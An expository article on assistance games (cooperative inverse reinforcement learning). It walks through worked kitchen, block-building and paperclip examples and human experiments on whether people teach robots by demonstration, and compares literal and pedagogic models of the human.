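# Human-robot coadaptation and the fixed human policy in assistance games

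## What does an assistance game assume about the person?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a robot that helps a person without initially knowing what the person wants. The robot and the person receive the same reward, but the reward depends on a quantity that only the person knows, so the robot has to work out what she wants while helping her. "Robot" here means any artificial agent, including a desktop program that guesses which folder its user is looking for. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gave an early version of the model. Most later work builds on the version in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), so the games are also called CIRL.

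Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) give a kitchen example in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A person and a robot have bread, meat and tomatoes. The person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes), but she can't tell the robot directly which one. This restriction represents the difficulty people have in specifying what they want. At each step, the person and the robot each prepare one unit of one ingredient, or nothing. Both score 1 if they make the meal she wants and 0 otherwise.

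If she starts with a tomato, the robot can tell which dish she wants. If she starts with meat, which both recipes need in equal amounts, the robot may learn nothing, or it may learn a good deal if she would have started with something else for the other dish. What an action reveals depends on what the person would have done under a different goal, which the robot never observes.

### The definition

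Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the game as a tuple:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of world states (in the kitchen, what the human and robot have prepared so far). $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot. The transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ gives the probability of each next state. $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters, here the two recipes, and $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward the human and robot share. $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ is a prior distribution over starting states and parameters. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$.

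The game begins with a draw of $s_0$ and $\theta$ from $P_0$. Only the person observes $\theta$. From then on, both the person and the robot see the current state and each other's actions. In the 2016 definition, they act simultaneously. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the person moves first in each step and the robot responds. In both versions, the team aims to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards.

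This already assumes a lot about the person. She knows $\theta$ from the start, and $\theta$ never changes. She also knows the prior, so she can calculate what the robot believes at any point in the game. In the reviews published online by NIPS (2016), the conference where the paper appeared, one referee found it strange that both parties should know the distribution over $\theta$, and suggested reading $P_0$ as simply the robot's own starting belief. That is a natural reading, but a person who chooses actions for their effect on the robot's belief still has to know what that belief is.

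The definition does not specify how either party behaves. Each party follows a policy, a rule that determines what it does given what it has observed. The person's policy $\pi^H$ and the robot's policy $\pi^R$ can both use the whole history of states and actions, but only $\pi^H$ can also use $\theta$. A best response is a policy that achieves the highest shared reward given the other party's policy. In an equilibrium, each policy is a best response to the other, so neither party can increase the reward by changing its policy alone. The optimal policy pair is the pair with the highest shared reward. It is always an equilibrium, but many equilibria are not optimal.

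A two-move version of the kitchen example shows why. The person sets out bread or meat, at equal cost, and the robot then cooks one of the two dishes. Bread could stand for the sandwich and meat for the soup, or the other way round. Either code produces the right meal every time if both use it, so both pairs of policies are optimal, but a person who uses one code with a robot that uses the other always gets the wrong meal. In another equilibrium, she always sets out bread and the robot ignores her choice and always cooks whichever dish the prior favours. Neither can improve the outcome alone, since the robot would ignore any change in her choice, and her choice never varies with the dish she wants.

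### The coordinator and the robot's belief

Two agents who share a reward but hold different information face a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, and the running time of general algorithms for finding an optimal policy pair in such problems grows doubly exponentially. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues get around this by reducing the game to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has a single decision maker who can't see the full state. They prove in Theorem 1 that every CIRL game has such a POMDP with $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states, and that for any policy pair in the game the POMDP has a policy that earns the same sum of discounted rewards.

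The construction comes from Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*. They imagine a coordinator who sees only the information that all team members share. The right action for the person depends on $\theta$, which the coordinator can't see, so it gives her a prescription, a function from her private information to an action. In the full kitchen, a single move by the coordinator might tell the person to prepare bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup, and tell the robot to prepare bread in either case.

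The equivalence holds in both directions. A coordinator could have issued any strategies the team members use, and the members can work out for themselves anything the coordinator would issue, because it relies only on information they all have. So nobody needs to build the coordinator. Nayyar and colleagues give a toy problem with two controllers and yes-or-no variables, where brute force has to evaluate 256 strategy pairs and the coordinator only 32.

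Assistance games suit this treatment unusually well because $\theta$ is the only private information and the person learns it only once, so the hidden state doesn't have to include anyone's history of observations. The coordinator's action set is still large, with $|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |A^R|$ actions. In the kitchen, with four actions each and two recipes, the coordinator has 64 actions. With ten recipes it would have more than four million. Malik and colleagues later removed the exponential factor by calculating the person's best response inside each planning step. Large sets of goals remain hard, though, and the building environment in *AssistanceZero* (2025) has around $10^{400}$ possible reward parameters.

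By Corollary 1, which follows from the reduction, some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$, except that the person also uses $\theta$ itself. The robot does not need to remember how it came to its belief. Statisticians call a summary like this state and belief a sufficient statistic. Two of the NIPS referees objected to the argument. One said that the paper did not define the coordinator's problem formally, and the other thought the proof of Theorem 1 was either wrong or unclear. These objections seem more serious for the write-up than for the result, since Nayyar and colleagues prove the general equivalence in full for finite sets of states, observations and actions.

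However, the corollary only covers a pair of policies chosen together. Nayyar and colleagues point out that if one team member follows an arbitrary strategy, a partner who relies only on the common belief may no longer be giving a best response, because that strategy may react to parts of the history that the belief leaves out. A person who stops trusting the robot after one bad guess is reacting to that kind of detail.

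Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that computing the optimal pair of policies is "not the same as 'solving' a CIRL game". It gives the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the person learns $\theta$. In their conclusion, they concede that the reduction treats both parties as programmable, which is "clearly infeasible in reality", and they leave to future work the question of how two independent actors arrive at policies that suit each other.

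### Environment, partner or learner

Researchers have filled the gap with three quite different people.

Fern and colleagues treat the person as part of the environment. Their model, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, includes her policy alongside the transition rule. The policy depends only on the current state and her goal, and it may be a poor one. They assume that she is "oblivious to the presence and beliefs of the assistant". If the assistant doesn't know her policy, it starts from a prior that favours nearly optimal policies and revises its estimate each time she reaches a goal. The assistant's estimate can change, but the model gives her no way to change her policy in response to the assistant.

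Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the family of methods that infer a reward function from behaviour, also treats the person's policy as fixed but assumes she is more competent. She pursues her goal well, or nearly well, as if no robot were learning from her. This is the literal human, whose behaviour CIRL calls demonstration by expert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best response to that fixed policy, though the policy is not always her best response to a robot that learns this way.

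"Nearly well" usually means the Boltzmann model, or noisily rational human:

$$\pi^H(a^H \mid s; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, a^H; \theta)\big)$$

$Q$ is the value of taking an action and continuing from there, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks better actions. When two actions differ in value by 1, she picks the better one about 73 percent of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 95 percent at $\beta = 3$. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random. In the limit as $\beta$ grows, she takes only the best action, choosing with equal probability among any that tie.

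Whether the formula treats the human as fixed depends on $Q$. If $Q$ is the value of working alone, it doesn't include the robot's policy, and the person behaves the same way whatever the robot does. Malik and colleagues instead require $Q$ to account for the robot's planned replies, so changing the robot's plan also changes the person's choices. They introduced noise because the robot policy from the original reduction is optimal only if the person always picks the best action.

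When her policy responds to the robot's in this way, and the robot's responds to hers, she is an equilibrium partner. The analyst then holds this pair of policies fixed. Her behaviour can still vary a great deal during play, because her policy may depend on the robot's current belief, but the policy itself does not change. If an engineer changes the robot, the analyst computes a new pair, and in the model the person plays her half of it from the first move, without practice or early mistakes.

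A person who learns from experience changes her policy as she finds out what the robot does. A model can hold fixed at most the reward function, the available actions and perhaps the rule by which she learns. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models both the person and the robot as learners over many rounds, and even lets $\theta$ differ from one round to the next.

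### When the policy shifts unnoticed

The choice between these models matters because the robot can't interpret an action without one. After it sees $a^H$ in state $s$, it updates its belief $b$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \pi^H(a^H \mid s, b; \theta)$$

The second factor is the person's policy. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac stress that the update therefore depends on her entire policy, including what she would have done if she had different goals.

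Their block-building task shows how much can hang on this. Two blocks already stand one on top of the other. The person will add one block and then the robot will add one. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Say the robot gives A a probability of 1/4, and she puts her block at the side. A perfectly rational literal human who wanted A would always do this, and one who wanted B would do it half the time. The robot's belief in A rises to

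$$\frac{\tfrac14 \cdot 1}{\tfrac14 \cdot 1 + \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac12} = 0.4$$

and B remains the better bet. Now suppose that she is a pedagogic human, one who chooses actions partly for what they tell the robot. If she wanted B she would have gone on top, since that costs her nothing and removes the doubt. The same block in the same place now makes A certain.

A person who learns can switch from one of these policies to the other without telling the robot. She may notice that the robot finishes shape B whenever it is in doubt, and start placing blocks at the side only when she wants A. The robot, still assuming she is literal, gives A a probability of 0.4 and finishes B. The opposite mistake is worse. If the robot assumes she is using the code and she isn't, a block at the side makes it certain that she wants A, although with these numbers she wants B three times out of five. Bayes' rule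 can't raise a probability from zero, so the robot will continue to rule out B whatever she does afterwards.

If the person changes her policy, more data may not correct the robot's belief as it would with ordinary noise. The robot multiplies its belief by the probability of each new action under a policy she has stopped using, so it can assign steadily more probability to the wrong goal. To detect the change, it would have to track how she chooses as well as what she wants, and a belief about $\theta$ alone covers only what she wants.

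Five conclusions drawn from assistance games depend on a person who stays fixed or who already plays her half of a matched pair, and each needs testing against a person who learns:

1. People should teach, choosing some actions for what they reveal about the goal.
2. The robot's belief about $\theta$, together with the current state, is all that it needs to remember.
3. A robot that expects people to teach does better than one that takes their actions literally.
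4. Helping while still learning the reward beats learning the reward first and acting on it later.
5. A robot that is uncertain about $\theta$ has reason to defer to the person.

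## Why should a person teach instead of acting as if alone?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small game about office supplies to argue for teaching. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. Each item adds its worth to the shared reward, whoever makes it. The person goes first and makes two staples, one of each item, or two paperclips. The robot sees what she made and ends the game by making 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

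This is an apprenticeship game, in which the robot can watch the person during a learning phase and then works without her during a deployment phase. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that, because the robot gets no more evidence about θ in deployment, it should act as if θ were equal to the mean of its belief. If that mean is $m$, 90 staples are worth $90(1-m)$, 90 paperclips are worth $90m$, and 50 of each are worth 50 for any $m$. Making 50 of each is therefore best when $m$ is between 4/9 and 5/9.

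### What the literal pair earns

A literal human makes two staples if θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if it is above. She makes one of each only if θ is exactly 1/2, which has probability zero if every value of θ is equally likely.

After two staples, the robot's belief is uniform between 0 and 1/2, with a mean of 1/4. Ninety staples are then worth 67.5 on average, so it makes those. After two paperclips it makes 90 paperclips, for the same reason. If it ever saw one of each, it would conclude that θ is 1/2 and make 50 of each, worth 50 instead of 45. The item she prefers is worth 3/4 on average, and without discounting the pair earns

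$$2\cdot\tfrac34 + 90\cdot\tfrac34 = 69.$$

Suppose the robot's policy stays the same but the person can change hers. If θ is 0.49, making two staples is worth 1.02, and the robot follows with 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each item instead, hers are worth only 1, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. The robot's items gain 4.1 in value, while hers lose only 0.02.

For any θ below 1/2, two staples lead to a total of $92(1-\theta)$ and one of each leads to 51. One of each is better when

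$$92(1-\theta) < 51, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \theta > \tfrac{41}{92}.$$

By symmetry, the same holds above 1/2 until θ reaches 51/92. The gain is largest at θ = 1/2, where she raises the total from 46 to 51, and it falls in a straight line to zero at both ends of the interval. Averaged over all values of θ, it comes to

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{10}{92}\cdot 5 = \tfrac{25}{92} \approx 0.27,$$

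so the new pair earns about 69.27.

The robot has no reason to change its policy in response. If the human makes one of each, θ now lies between 41/92 and 51/92, but its mean is still 1/2, so making 50 of each is still the robot's best response. If she makes two staples, the mean is now about 0.22, so making 90 staples is an even better response than before. The new pair of policies is therefore in equilibrium, unlike the pair formed by the literal human and her robot.

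Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the game to prove that, in some apprenticeship games, the best response to a robot that expects a literal human is not to be literal (Theorem 3). The theorem shows that such games exist but does not give the size of the loss.

Here the loss is only about 0.4 percent, but there was very little to gain. If the robot knew θ exactly and the person made whatever she liked best, the pair would earn about 69.28, so teaching recovers roughly 98 percent of the possible improvement. The robot has only three options, and a literal demonstration already leads it to the right one for almost every θ. Teaching is worth more when literal behaviour often leads the robot to the wrong choice, as in the cooking tasks below.

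The calculation leaves out the difficulty of discovering this policy by experience. As long as a person acts literally, she never makes one of each, so she never sees how the robot would respond. If θ is close to 1/2, she loses little by trying it. If θ is 0.2, a single try reduces the total from 73.6 to 51, and what she learns is no use to her unless her preferences change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that designers should expect "experienced users" to give demonstrations optimized for fast learning. That seems plausible, but users don't gain experience in their game, since they know the robot's response to every action from the start.

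### Demonstrations on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared literal and instructive demonstrations by simulated people in a navigation task. In the first half of each game, the simulated person steers the robot around a grid, starting from the middle. In the second half, the robot starts from a random square and steers itself. The reward of a square depends on how close it is to each of several centres. The person and the robot both know where the centres are, but only the person knows how much closeness to each one counts towards the reward. These weights, $\theta$, can be positive or negative.

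The robot uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the demonstration as the work of a noisy literal human. It then picks weights under which she would be expected to collect the same total of each feature as in the demonstration. An exact best response to this robot is expensive to compute, so the authors approximate it. Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the feature totals along a path $\tau$, and $\phi_\theta$ the totals the robot would expect on average from someone with weights $\theta$. The instructive demonstration is

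$$\tau^H = \arg\max_\tau \; \phi(\tau)^\top\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the reward she collects along the path. The second penalizes a path whose totals would lead the robot to infer weights other than hers, and $\eta$ sets how much reward she will give up to avoid that. $\eta$ was chosen by cross-validation before the games began.

In an example with two areas of high reward, a person acting as if alone goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where the reward is highest. A person who is teaching visits both areas, which improves the robot's estimate of the reward across the whole map.

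The main experiment tested both kinds of demonstration on two types of map, one with three features and one with ten, using 500 random sets of weights for each type. It measured the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true weights, and it used two measures of the estimate's error. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures (p < .0001 for each). Their advantage on the two error measures was larger with three features than with ten, which the paper attributes to an easier teaching problem.

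A follow-up experiment varied how close to optimal the robot expects the person to be, and teaching worked best at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from any path. If it expects perfect behaviour, many different weights are consistent with the same path, so the person can't show it which ones are right. The person therefore has more ways to communicate when the robot's model allows for some noise.

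These results support the theorem in a less contrived setting. They provide little evidence about people, since the "person" is a program that is given the robot's inference method and a teaching parameter tuned in advance.

### A noisy person who anticipates the robot

Real people make mistakes. They also face a regress in which they have to consider what the robot believes, the robot has to consider what they think it believes, and so on. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) avoids the regress by looking for a rule for the person and a rule for the robot that are consistent with each other. The pedagogic person chooses noisily, favouring actions that lead to better results given how the robot will interpret them. The pragmatic robot interprets each action on the assumption that the person chose it that way.

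This model assumes that the person sees the robot's action $a^R$ before she commits to her own, because people can usually predict a robot's movement from its beginning. It also assumes that she can work out the robot's belief $b$ from its behaviour, and it treats her errors in doing so as part of the noise. Her policy is then the Boltzmann model with a value, $Q(s,b,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, that also depends on the robot's belief and action.

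The robot uses this policy in Bayes' rule to get its next belief $b'$. The value $Q$ in turn depends on $b'$, because the belief determines how the robot will act later:

$$Q = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q'].$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, and $Q'$ is the value at the next step, when the robot acts on $b'$. The person's choice and the robot's interpretation of it therefore depend on each other. Fisac and colleagues solve for the two together, working backwards from the end of the task. On the last move, only the immediate reward matters, because no later action can benefit from teaching. On the move before, they look for action values and belief updates that are consistent with each other, and then they repeat the calculation for each earlier move.

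Nothing in this calculation rewards the person for informing the robot. She teaches only when a better-informed robot will help her more.

In one example, a person in a kitchen wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On the second turn she waits. Someone who wanted salad would have been more likely to add spinach, so the pragmatic robot concludes that she wants soup. A literal robot, which assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe, doesn't draw that conclusion, and the meal goes wrong. The person does the same thing in both cases, so all of the improvement comes from how the robot interprets her actions.

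They then calculated the chance of success with four possible recipes and a robot that starts with no preference among them:

| How the person chooses | Literal human, literal robot | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| Boltzmann, β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| Boltzmann, β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These gains are far larger than the 0.4 percent in the paperclip game. At β = 2.5, a rather noisy teacher does about as well as a literal human who never makes a mistake. At β = 1, the human's choices are so erratic that neither arrangement works well. Both the human's and the robot's behavior differ between the two arrangements, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from her teaching and how much from how the robot interprets it.

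There may also be more than one solution, as with the two codes for bread and meat. Fisac and colleagues point out that people tend to settle on a salient option in such cases, for example by pressing a red button to ask for a red object, but they leave modeling this tendency to later work. Until that is done, the robot's designer has to pick one solution and hope that the person has picked the same one.

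### Planning for her reply

Malik and colleagues made such games much faster to solve and allowed for more kinds of human error. Their method relies on the person knowing θ. The planner works backwards, so it already has the robot's planned reply to each of her actions. It can then calculate what each action is worth to her for one recipe at a time, without searching over the coordinator's prescriptions.

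Let $\sigma$ be a plan for the robot, consisting of an action $a^R$ now and a further plan $\sigma(a^H)$ for each thing the person might do. For a perfectly rational person, the value of the plan is

$$V_\sigma(s,\theta) = R(s;\theta) + \gamma\max_{a^H}\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)\,V_{\sigma(a^H)}(s',\theta).$$

This is the modified Bellman update. The maximum over $a^H$ is her best response, so the planner chooses only the robot's action. The number of options at each step falls from the coordinator's $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\cdot|A^R|$ to $|A^R|$, which is 4 in the kitchen however many recipes there are. Malik and colleagues prove that the robot policy is still optimal.

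With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard exact method took 395 seconds and the paper's method took 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory on a 16-gigabyte machine, while the paper's method handled six recipes in about a third of a second.

The solutions include some deliberate signalling. In the game with a sandwich and a soup, the robot begins by preparing meat. A person who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Waiting would waste a turn if she were working alone, but adding any ingredient might confuse the robot about which dish she wants. The sandwich still needs two slices of bread, and she and the robot can each prepare one on the next turn.

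To allow for mistakes, Malik and colleagues replace the maximum with an average over her actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one. The method works for any known rule that turns her action values into probabilities, such as the Boltzmann model or ε-greedy choice. In ε-greedy choice, she picks at random a small fraction ε of the time and otherwise picks the best action. They also tested a bias towards waiting, modelled as a bonus of 0.25 each time she waits.

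They then paired different simulated people with robots trained on different assumptions about them, in a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes. When the person taught, the pair made the right meal more than 90 percent of the time, averaged over the robots' training assumptions, whether or not her choices were noisy. When she acted literally, the pair succeeded about 70 percent of the time if she was rational and about 40 percent if she wasn't. This suggests that her teaching accounts for much of the pair's success even when the robot is somewhat wrong about how rational she is.

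The person in the model may be noisy or biased, but the planner needs the rule that turns her action values into choices. The model doesn't cover a person who misunderstands the robot's plan or one who gradually comes to understand it. The modeled person responds to the robot without learning, so she would wait in order to signal "sandwich" even the first time she met it.

### Do people teach?

Before either of these models appeared, Ho, Littman and colleagues tested whether people act differently when someone is going to learn from them (*Showing versus Doing*, 2016). They recruited 60 people online for each of two experiments and divided each group into a Do condition and a Show condition.

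In the first experiment, participants moved through a grid to one of three goals. People in the Do condition earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal. People in the Show condition earned a bonus based on how well a partner did on the task, and the partner would see their moves but not know the goal. Every path to the goal eventually reveals it, but some reveal it later than others. Going right and then up, for example, may look at first like a path to a different goal.

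For each of two goals, the researchers could distinguish a more revealing path from a less revealing one in three trials. Show participants took the more revealing path in an average of 1.82 of the three trials, compared with 1.05 for Do participants. On the way to the remaining goal, Show participants swerved more often than Do participants, which the researchers' model had not predicted. The researchers suggest that participants may have swerved to signal that they were moving directly towards the goal, so people apparently have their own ideas about what will be clear to an observer.

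The second experiment was closer to an assistance game, because participants had to convey a reward function that their partner would use elsewhere. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe or lost the player two points, and participants knew which. Those in the Show condition learned that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would count toward the participant's own bonus. Each condition had 29 participants after exclusions.

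Participants in the Do condition mostly took efficient routes to the goal. Those in the Show condition went out of their way to step on different safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when safe white ones were available, and went back and forth where two safe colours met. On average, they returned to an already visited tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the Do condition. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the rewards better from the Show paths. Whether a robot should also expect teaching is a separate question.

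Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, reanalyzed the data from these 58 people using a more detailed model of planning. A model of someone simply pursuing the goal was adequate for the Do condition but not for the Show condition, where a model of someone also planning for an observer's beliefs fitted much better. This makes it unlikely that Show participants were just moving more randomly.

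New participants then saw the paths and judged which colours were safe. Seeing a Show path instead of a Do path raised the odds of a correct judgement by a factor of about 1.5. Telling the observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14. Most of the benefit came from what the teacher did, and a smaller part from the observer knowing that the teacher was trying to communicate.

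So people can teach by demonstration, and do so without training when they have a reason to. This supports the first conclusion drawn from assistance games, with some reservations. The instructions told participants that they had an audience and that the bonus depended on what the audience learned, whereas a person cooking with a robot has to notice both things for herself. Teaching also required almost no sacrifice in the coloured-tile task, where the two groups won about the same number of points, but in the paperclip game the person has to accept a loss on her own turn. Another task in the 2020 work did deduct a point per step, and Ho and colleagues report that planning for an observer's beliefs again predicted what people did, this time when they were showing how certain tiles worked.

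In the coloured-tile task, participants also never saw what their partner learned, so they relied on their existing idea of a learner. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would adjust their teaching to a robot that kept misunderstanding them.

In a small pilot by Malik and colleagues, twelve participants, ten of them with technical backgrounds, cooked with two virtual robots in turn. The experimenters described one as a student that expected to be taught and the other as an observer that would only watch. The student robot was only marginally more successful overall (p = 0.08), with a clear advantage only when there were five possible recipes. Ten of the twelve participants preferred it.

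Many participants said they behaved in much the same way with both robots. One said that whichever robot she had, she was "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". This may be reasonable, since Theorem 3 shows that teaching can help even with a robot that expects literal behaviour. But a person who teaches out of habit, following a fixed policy that doesn't depend on the robot, would behave the same way.

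## What if the robot misjudges whether the person is teaching?

A robot can't observe whether a person is teaching. It may take a teacher's actions literally, or read a message into the actions of someone who is just doing a task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake does more damage.

In one of Milli and Dragan's examples, a robot knows that it may use the pavement, and it watches a person walk to a goal to learn whether it may also cross the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, but a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. If the person keeps to the pavement, the literal robot thinks it somewhat more likely that the grass is out of bounds, while the pragmatic robot (which Milli and Dragan call pedagogic) is far more confident of it. The literal robot therefore infers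 too little if the person was teaching, and the pragmatic robot infers too much if she wasn't.

### A ranking of the four pairs

Milli and Dragan write $U(H,R)$ for the payoff that a human with policy $H$ and a robot with policy $R$ share. It can be the reward the pair earns or the accuracy of the robot's guess about θ. Starting from a literal human $H_0$, they define

$$R_k = \mathrm{BR}(H_k), \qquad H_{k+1} = \mathrm{IR}(R_k).$$

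BR is a best response. IR is an "improving response", which is any policy $H_{k+1}$ for which $U(H_{k+1},R_k) \ge U(H_k,R_k)$. $R_0$ is the literal robot, $H_1$ is the pedagogic human and $R_1$ is the pragmatic robot.

An engineer can in principle compute the robot's best response, but Milli and Dragan consider it unrealistic to expect one from a person, who would have to find the most informative possible demonstration every time. The weaker condition allows her to make any mistakes, as long as her new policy does at least as well as her old one with the same robot.

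They then prove that, in any game with a shared payoff,

$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1).$$

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$, so $R_1$ can't do better with the same human.
2. $H_1$ is an improving response to $R_0$, so $H_0$ can't do better with the same robot.
3. $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$, so $R_0$ can't do better with the same human.

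The block-building task, in which shape A needs both new blocks at the side and shape B needs one of them on top, gives an idea of the sizes involved. Let the prior probability of A be 1/4, and assume that neither party makes mistakes. The chances of building the right shape are then:

| Pair | She wants A | She wants B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot | 100% | 100% | 100% |
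| Pedagogic human, literal robot | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| Literal human, literal robot | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| Literal human, pragmatic robot | 100% | 50% | 62.5% |

The literal robot always builds B because its belief in A never rises above 0.4. The pragmatic robot builds A whenever the human starts at the side. A literal human who wants B starts there half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wrong shape.

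When the person and the robot both start out literal, it matters who changes first. If the person begins to teach and the robot then becomes pragmatic, the payoff can't fall at either step. If the robot becomes pragmatic first, success in the block task drops from 75 to 62.5 percent and stays there until the person begins to teach. A cautious designer would therefore let people learn to teach before changing how the robot interprets them. This assumes that the person's teaching is an improvement. The definition of an improving response guarantees that in the model, but a real person may teach in a way that confuses the robot.

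The choice of which robot to build depends on how many people teach, not just on the ranking. If a share $p$ of people teach, the pragmatic robot succeeds $62.5 + 37.5p$ percent of the time in the block task, while the literal robot always succeeds 75 percent of the time. The pragmatic robot therefore does better when more than a third of people teach. The literal robot is more robust in that its results vary less with whether the person is teaching.

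### Sixty people and eight reward functions

Milli and Dragan tested the two robots on demonstrations from the 60-person coloured-tile experiment by Ho and colleagues. Each of the three colours could be safe or carry a penalty, which gave eight possible reward functions. Both robots initially assigned all eight equal probability, then chose the most probable one after seeing a demonstration.

The literal robot assumed a Boltzmann-rational person pursuing points. The pragmatic robot assumed that she also earned a bonus whenever her move raised the literal robot's belief $b_t(\theta)$ in the true reward function:

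$$r' = r + \kappa\,\big(b_{t+1}(\theta) - b_t(\theta)\big).$$

Here κ measures how much she cares about teaching. Milli and Dragan took the values of κ and the noise parameters from earlier work, where they had been chosen to match these same demonstrations, so the pragmatic robot had a well-tuned model.

As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot with literal people was significantly less accurate than the literal robot with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were trying to teach. That difference was not significant, so it doesn't show that a robot should take teachers literally, but the pragmatic robot had no detectable advantage in the situation it was built for. In simulations where the humans followed the models exactly, the pragmatic robot did better with teachers, as expected. The problem is therefore that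 people don't teach the way the model assumes.

Some of the people asked to teach may not have done so, or may have done so only part of the time. The literal model fit 89.7 percent of participants in the literal condition better than the pedagogic model did, while the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 percent of those in the teaching condition. Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70 percent of people followed the pedagogic model and the rest followed the literal one. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

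They also tried a version in which each person switches between the two models from one move to the next, following the pedagogic one with probability α. (This α is unrelated to how readily someone adapts to a robot.) The best single value for the whole teaching group was 0.5, and the pragmatic robot was right 97 percent of the time with simulated people who used that value. When each simulated person instead had a value estimated from one real participant, accuracy fell to 90 percent again. The individual estimates tended to cluster in two groups, so few participants were close to the average the robot was designed for.

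Even at 90 percent, the pragmatic robot outperformed the literal one in the simulations, so mixed strategies explain only part of the pragmatic robot's poor result with real people. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to unidentified departures from the model, and they regard robustness to these as the better reason for choosing a literal robot. That is a sensible precaution, but the evidence comes from one task and one model of teaching.

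Stopping the recursion early may also make the robot fragile. In *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) study teachers and learners who keep adjusting to each other until their plans stop changing. They prove that small changes in the starting assumptions change the final plans only slightly. They argue that models that stop after a step or two are much more sensitive to errors about the other party.

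In the block task, suppose that the shapes are equally likely and that the teacher picks each block in proportion to how strongly it would make the robot believe in her shape. When she wants B, one round of adjustment only halves the chance that she starts at the side, from 1/2 to 1/4. The next two rounds lower it to 1/6 and then 1/8, and it reaches zero only in the limit. The proof by Wang and colleagues offers little protection here because it covers small disagreements between two parties who both complete the recursion, and a literal human doesn't begin it.

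### Better predictions, worse guesses

Giving the robot a more accurate model of people may not fix this problem. Milli and Dragan tested the model that switches between literal and pedagogic moves. It predicted the teaching demonstrations far better than either pure model, but the robot that used it guessed the reward function no more accurately.

They construct a small example to show how this can happen. In kitchen terms, suppose a robot has nine observations of a person's first ingredient. On three occasions she wanted a sandwich, and took bread twice and meat once. On six occasions she wanted soup, and took meat twice and tomatoes four times. Two models of her agree that she takes bread two thirds of the time and meat one third when she wants a sandwich. They differ about soup:

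| Model of a person who wants soup | Bread | Meat | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly. It gives the nine choices a joint probability of $(2/3)^6(1/3)^3$, which is four times Model 2's $(2/3)^4(1/3)^5$.

Now the robot has to infer the dish from the ingredient, treating the two dishes as equally likely beforehand. Under both models bread always means a sandwich and tomatoes always mean soup, so only the three occasions with meat matter. With Model 1 the robot gives each dish a probability of 1/2, and the probability it assigns to the three true answers together is $(1/2)^3 = 0.125$. With Model 2 it gives soup a probability of 2/3, and the joint probability is $(1/3)(2/3)^2 \approx 0.148$. The model that predicts her behaviour worse infers her goals better. (Milli and Dragan print the last power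 as a cube, which would reverse the result, but their nine data points give a square.)

Bayes' rule explains the difference. For any model $m$ and prior $p$,

$$m(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta) = m(\theta \mid x)\,m(x).$$

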